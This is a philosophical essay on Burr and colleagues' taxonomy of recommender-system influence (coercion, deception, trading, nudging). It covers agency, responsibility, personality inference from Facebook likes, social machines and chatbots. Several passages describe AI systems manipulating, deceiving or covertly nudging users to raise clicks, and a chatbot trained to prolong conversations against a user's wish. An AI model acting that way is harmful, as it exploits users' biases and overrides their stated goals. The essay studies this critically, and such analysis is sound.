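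A broad category of persuasion also has some merit. Carroll and colleagues point out that graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body aren't clearly manipulative, even though they may give smokers no new information and work on their emotions. So it would be a mistake to classify every influence that bypasses reasoning as manipulation. A better revision would keep nudging as a category and separate nudges that are open, or that people would accept if they understood them, from those that depend on concealment.

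### Coercion and deception

Carroll and colleagues use a narrower definition of coercion from the philosopher Allen Wood, which is limiting someone's acceptable choices to a single option. The victim's judgement works normally, since taking the only acceptable option is rational. Burr and colleagues call a promotional video that viewers can't skip a mild form of coercion, but it would not usually meet Wood's definition because, as they note, users can leave at any time. It would be coercion in Wood's sense if leaving were unacceptable, for instance if the video came before emergency instructions available nowhere else.

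Elsewhere, Carroll and colleagues distinguish persuasion from coercion by awareness and consent. People who know about an influence are persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. By this test, someone who sits resentfully through the video might count as coerced after all, unless staying on the page amounts to assent. The 2018 definition avoids that question because it depends only on whether the service has removed an option or attached a condition. But it also puts a minor annoyance in the same category as a serious threat.

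The two works also classify deception differently. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, which need not involve false beliefs and can be done with true statements. For example, someone who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane might mention several real recent crashes. In the 2018 taxonomy, this is deception if it misrepresents how dangerous the flight is, and nudging if it only frightens the friend. Classifying it requires knowing what the friend came to believe, as well as whether each statement was true.

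### Classifying influence without settling intent

The best defence of the taxonomy is that people can use it without first settling what an algorithm intends. An auditor can look for coercion by checking which options a service removes or makes conditional, for deception by comparing items with their descriptions, and for trading by examining what each side stands to gain. To test for nudging, the auditor can change only the order of the items and see whether people choose differently.

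This reply has some practical weight because of how the law treats intent. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation in finance has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American law on deceptive trade practices doesn't require intent, but courts still treat it as key evidence and have little precedent for finding it in an algorithm. A regulator who had to prove intent before acting against a recommender system might never be able to act.

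The reply is weakest for nudging, where it is most needed. If people click more on an item when it is listed first, its position influenced them, but not necessarily through a bias, because they may reasonably have taken the top position as a sign that it was relevant. One way to find out would be to tell them how the system ordered the list and see whether they still made the same choice. This would test for covertness, which the taxonomy leaves out.

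## Is a recommender system an agent?

An auditor can use the taxonomy to classify a recommender system's influence without deciding what the system intends, but Burr and colleagues still model the system as an agent with goals and beliefs. They mean this in a weak sense. For them, an intelligent software agent (ISA) makes decisions that fit its preferences and are based on some representation of its environment, but it needn't have feelings or understand what it is doing.

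Cristianini's later work shows how weak this sense of "agent" is. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, wrote that people use the language of belief and utility for such systems "for convenience and not necessity". They cited the 2018 paper on this point and counted a thermostat among goal-driven systems. Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021), in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, added a test. It must be possible to model a goal-driven agent's choices as based on expected utility, and the agent must do better than random at bringing about some outcome. A recommender system passes if it gets more clicks than a random selection of the same items would. So recommender systems are agents in this sense, but it is harder to say whether describing them this way hides anything important.

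### What the model leaves out

In the 2018 model, one ISA interacts with one user. The designer chooses the ISA's utility function, which stays fixed, and the user's beliefs are separate from what the user values. Burr and colleagues defend this as an idealisation that lets them focus on behaviour and ignore details such as whether the user has a phone or a computer. That is reasonable as long as the missing details don't change the answer.

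The model's most obvious omission is the company behind the ISA. Saying that an ISA steers users to increase its own utility makes the ISA sound like the source of the problem, although somebody at the company decided that clicks would count as utility. Burr and colleagues do write that the utility function reflects the goals of whoever developed the ISA, but their model has only two utility functions, the ISA's and the user's, so it has no place for the company's decision or the reasons behind it. The model also treats the reward as fixed, whereas companies revise it, as Yahoo and Facebook did when they began to measure how long people stayed on a page. Using the model twice can repair this, with the company choosing a reward for the ISA and the ISA choosing items for the user. Burr and colleagues write that their analysis extends to other cases of control, and the formula allows this use.

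Many recommender systems also do nothing but predict clicks. A program that sorts articles by click probability may put a sensational one first without calculating what will happen next, and saying that it pursues a goal may suggest foresight that it lacks. But Burr and colleagues reasonably don't expect an artificial agent to work out the outcome of every action, because simple rules of thumb often produce effective behaviour. Sorting by click probability is such a rule, and it picks the same article as the full calculation would.

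This reply works better for immediate clicks than for long-term influence. Training a program to predict only the next click does not favour changing a reader now to get more clicks next month. But companies also run A/B tests, giving different versions of a system to different groups of users and keeping the version that does best. (Burr and colleagues mention Google's test of 41 shades of blue for its links.) If a company compares two news recommenders by how much people read over three months, it may keep the one that gave readers a taste for sensational stories, even though both were trained to predict only the next click. Any long-term optimisation then comes from the program and the company's tests together.

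A news site has writers and advertisers as well as readers. If sensational articles get more clicks, writers will probably produce more of them, and the ISA will choose from a different catalogue. The two-party model takes the catalogue as given. It also overstates each user's influence, since an ISA that learns from 100,000 similar readers will barely change if one of them stops clicking on sensational stories. Burr and colleagues knew that recommender systems pool data in this way, and their ride-sharing example has three utility functions, for the driver, the passenger and the ISA. Two parties are enough to analyse what a recommendation does to one reader, but not to explain why a whole site became more sensational.

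Separating beliefs from values is difficult in practice. Suppose a reader clicks on headlines about miracle cures. The reader may think each article has a 50% chance of being true and expect a utility of 4 if it is, or may think it has a 20% chance and expect a utility of 10. The expected utility is 2 in both cases, so the clicks look the same. An ISA can predict clicks without distinguishing the two cases, but anyone studying whether months of use changed a reader's beliefs or tastes must distinguish them. An experiment could help by telling readers that only 5% of these articles are true. If they accept this, the expected utility falls to 0.2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. If doing something else is worth 0.3, the first reader leaves and the second still clicks.

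Finally, some people may have no settled utility function to infer, a possibility Burr and colleagues raised when they discussed value alignment. This would also make parts of the taxonomy harder to apply. One could still identify coercion, because one can see that a service has removed an option without knowing what anyone values. One could also identify much deception, since a headline can be false whatever the reader wants. But trading is harder to identify if nobody can say what would count as a gain for the user. Nudging is also harder to identify if people form a preference only when they see the options, because they have no earlier preference to compare their choice with.

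The best reply is that preferences are often more stable than this. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that many choices stay much the same however the options are presented, and that researchers have to work hard to find framings that make a systematic difference. Some known effects also shrink with practice. People tend to demand more for an object they own than they would pay for it, but less so as they gain trading experience. The model should therefore work best for familiar choices.

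### Moral agency and responsibility

Burr and colleagues also consider whether ISAs are moral agents. They set out an argument from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), which gives three conditions for being an agent:

- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its own state according to some rules.
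- **Adaptivity:** the system can change those rules.

Whether something meets the conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the features an observer chooses to consider. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. An ISA meets the three conditions because it records what users do, selects recommendations and updates its model. Its recommendations can also help or harm people.

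Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability from responsibility. An accountable program can face censure, which for software means maintenance, removal or deletion, but it does not deserve reward or punishment as a responsible person might. Burr and colleagues object that moral agents arguably have to be morally responsible, and that animals people don't normally regard as moral agents would also meet the conditions. They add that many people think a moral agent must also be a moral patient, a being whose own treatment matters morally. It is plausible that at least some animals are moral patients, but much less plausible that current ISAs are.

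Burr and colleagues take no side on whether an intelligent software agent (ISA) is a moral agent, because what it does to people is morally significant either way. Their taxonomy doesn't depend on the answer, since a compulsory video restricts a viewer's options whether or not the program behind it is a moral agent.

It is harder to stay neutral about who should answer for the harm. Burr and colleagues write that an ISA "or its designers" should be accountable for restricting a user's autonomy, and they mention the possibility of censuring an ISA without further penalty for the company. But little will change if the company can replace a deleted program with another that has the same reward. Floridi and Sanders were responding to the real difficulty that large organisations and technical systems can cause harm no single person chose. With a recommender system, though, people at the company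 chose the reward and could have chosen a different one.

### Inferring traits from behaviour

Burr and Cristianini (2019), in *Can Machines Read our Minds?*, returned to the feedback loop between system and user and divided it into two parts. The system observes something about the user's state and then acts on it. The 2018 paper concentrated on the action, and the 2019 paper on the observation. Burr and Cristianini also replaced "intelligent software agent" with "intelligent system". The change didn't weaken their argument, which suggests that the feedback loop matters more to their analysis than agency does.

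They reviewed 26 studies of whether programs can infer psychological traits and mental states from behaviour. In most of them, researchers record a psychological measure for each person in a large group, such as a score on a personality test, and a sample of the person's behaviour, such as the pages they have liked on Facebook. A learning algorithm uses these pairs to fit a model that predicts the measure from the behaviour. The researchers can then apply the model to the behaviour of someone who never took the test.

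In the best-known example, from 2013, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the Facebook likes of 58,466 people to predict personality. Among the five main personality traits, their predictions correlated most strongly with scores for openness to experience (0.43) and least strongly with scores for conscientiousness (0.29). Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions account for only about 18% of the variation in openness scores and 8% in conscientiousness scores.

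Accuracy can also fall when a program is applied to new data or less obvious cases. One program recognised emotions in photographs of faces with 96% accuracy on the collection it was trained on, but only 65% across collections. Another identified the party of American politicians from their Twitter hashtags with 91% accuracy, but only 68% for users who seldom discussed politics. Burr and Cristianini acknowledged that many of the reported accuracies were too low for practical use, but noted that some organisations were trying to use such inferences to control people's behaviour anyway.

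Burr and Cristianini described four things a system could do with an inference: diagnose a condition, predict behaviour, persuade the user, or control the user's mental state. They considered control more speculative. It goes beyond the second-order effects discussed in the 2018 paper because a system would, for example, measure someone's mood and act to change the mood itself. They saw possible benefits for health and wellbeing but warned that small errors in measuring a person's state could lead to large errors in controlling it, as when a driver reverses with a trailer.

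Consent is difficult because people don't know what their behaviour reveals. Burr and Cristianini cite an experiment in which an idle Android phone sent Google about 900 data samples in 24 hours. They thought the need for consent depends on how an inference is used, since people may not mind one used to select an advertisement but object strongly to one used to alter their mood.

If P_i were a person's answer to "Are you glad you read this?", the same procedure would predict the considered judgments that Vendrov and Nixon wanted recommender systems to aim for. Predictions were less accurate for less political Twitter users, which supports Shah's doubts about how well such predictions would work for everyone.

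### Users as parts of the machine

The papers on social machines change the 2018 model more deeply. A social machine is a system in which people perform some of the tasks, as on an assembly line. Cristianini and Scantamburlo were most interested in machines whose participants pursue their own aims and may not know that they are doing a job. In the ESP game, for example, two strangers see the same picture and try to type the same word without communicating. Their best strategy is to type an obvious description, so the machine as a whole labels the pictures while the players have fun. According to Cristianini and colleagues, 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month.

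Recommender systems work in a similar way. People watch videos for their own reasons, and their choices supply the judgments the system needs to recommend videos to others. Users are part of the ISA's environment in the 2018 model but part of the agent in the later papers. Much of the rest is the same, including expected utility, feedback and the worry that the system's goals differ from its users'. Cristianini and Scantamburlo also reuse the four kinds of influence, now as ways for a machine to direct its participants.

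They applied the idea to algorithmic regulation, the publisher Tim O'Reilly's proposal to govern society through measurements and feedback instead of top-down enforcement. Ride-sharing apps already do something like this when they suspend drivers with poor ratings. A national version might use a score to determine which services a citizen can use. The 2018 model assumes that the user can always leave, which would no longer hold if citizens were enrolled automatically. An incentive that would count as trading on a shopping site could then become coercion.

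The later papers also revise the account of where goals come from. In the 2018 paper, the designer chooses the utility function. Cristianini and colleagues (2021) adopt the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's principle that "the purpose of a system is what it does". They conclude that a social machine has emergent goals, which may differ from its designers' intentions and drift as new people join. Yet they also write that a recommender system pursues an externally set goal, such as advertising revenue. One can reconcile these statements by distinguishing the reward that the company sets from the results that the software and its users produce together, such as an increasingly sensational news site.

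Beer's principle is too broad, because it implies that a video site that reliably drains phone batteries has the purpose of draining them. A stricter test could be whether the system would adjust if the result stopped occurring. A recommender system will try other videos if it loses clicks, but it won't adjust if phone batteries start lasting longer.

Cristianini and colleagues leave open who is responsible for a social machine, and ask whether a company should have to prevent fake news on a system it can't steer. Their definitions make the problem look harder than it is. They call a social machine autonomous only if its participants can't control it, and compare users to cogs. But a company that can't predict every result can still change the system's reward, limit how far a post spreads or switch the system off.

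Cristianini's *The Shortcut* (2023) includes a chapter called *Social Machines*, alongside chapters on mass persuasion, feedback loops and regulation. It opens with the idea that the intelligent agents people meet every day may include billions of participants, depending on where one draws the boundaries of the system. AIhub's *Interview with Nello Cristianini* (2023) leaves open whether such machines count as superhuman agents.

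If the agent's boundary is a matter of choice, one can draw it differently for different purposes. To test whether the order of a list affects what people click, it is enough to treat the program alone as the agent. An explanation of an echo chamber has to include the users as well. A decision about who should be held responsible for harm has to include the company, which is easy to overlook when the agent is defined as software and users.

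### When users can talk to the system

Burr and colleagues wrote in 2018 that people could not converse with intelligent software agents in rich spoken language, so the systems had to rely on feedback such as clicks. This assumption is out of date, because people can now tell a chatbot that a film must be short, that a child will be watching and that the last suggestion was too sad.

Trading benefits most from this, because the system can ask what the user wants instead of guessing. But information about why someone wants a product also makes it easier to sell them a worse one. Deception becomes more flexible too, because a chatbot can answer each person's doubts with a different false statement, whereas a misleading headline is the same for everyone who sees it. This makes auditing harder, since there is no fixed description to compare with the item.

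Coercion may be harder to notice in a chatbot than in a ranked list. A ranked list usually lets the user see the lower items, but a chatbot that recommends one hotel doesn't show what it left out. The user can still search elsewhere, so this is strictly a nudge. It comes closer to coercion if people do all their booking through the chatbot and it won't show certain hotels. A chatbot can also nudge through its wording, for example by describing one hotel warmly and another with a flat list of true facts.

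The taxonomy also has a gap when applied to conversation. Suppose a chatbot gives someone a sound argument for choosing the cheaper of two insurance policies. This is persuasion by the 2018 definition, but it isn't nudging, because it doesn't exploit a bias. It could count as trading if the chatbot also gains, but trading is about what each side gets, regardless of whether the argument was good. The gap mattered little when recommender systems mostly arranged items on a page. For chatbots, the taxonomy needs a separate category for giving reasons, and a way to deal with true reasons that a system selects because they all favour one side.

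Second-order effects could also grow. Koralus worries that people will need AI agents to cope with complicated choices but will gradually let them set their priorities, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life". Koralus presents this as a risk, not a measured effect. The paper's discussion of nudges draws on Thaler and Sunstein and does not cite Burr and colleagues, but it also rejects the idea that nudging is unavoidable. Koralus compares choices that nobody designed to old cities that grew without a planner.

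Koralus proposes that AI systems should help people inquire for themselves by asking questions, as Socrates did. In the 2018 paper's terms, such questions would be nudges to reason. Questions can also steer people. For example, asking a hesitant buyer "What would you regret missing?" encourages a purchase. But the buyer can answer back or ask a different question, which isn't possible with the order of a list.

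None of this changes the system's reward. Someone may tell a chatbot that they want to stop reading the news at night. Even if the chatbot interprets this correctly, it could still learn to offer them another story if its training rewards longer conversations.
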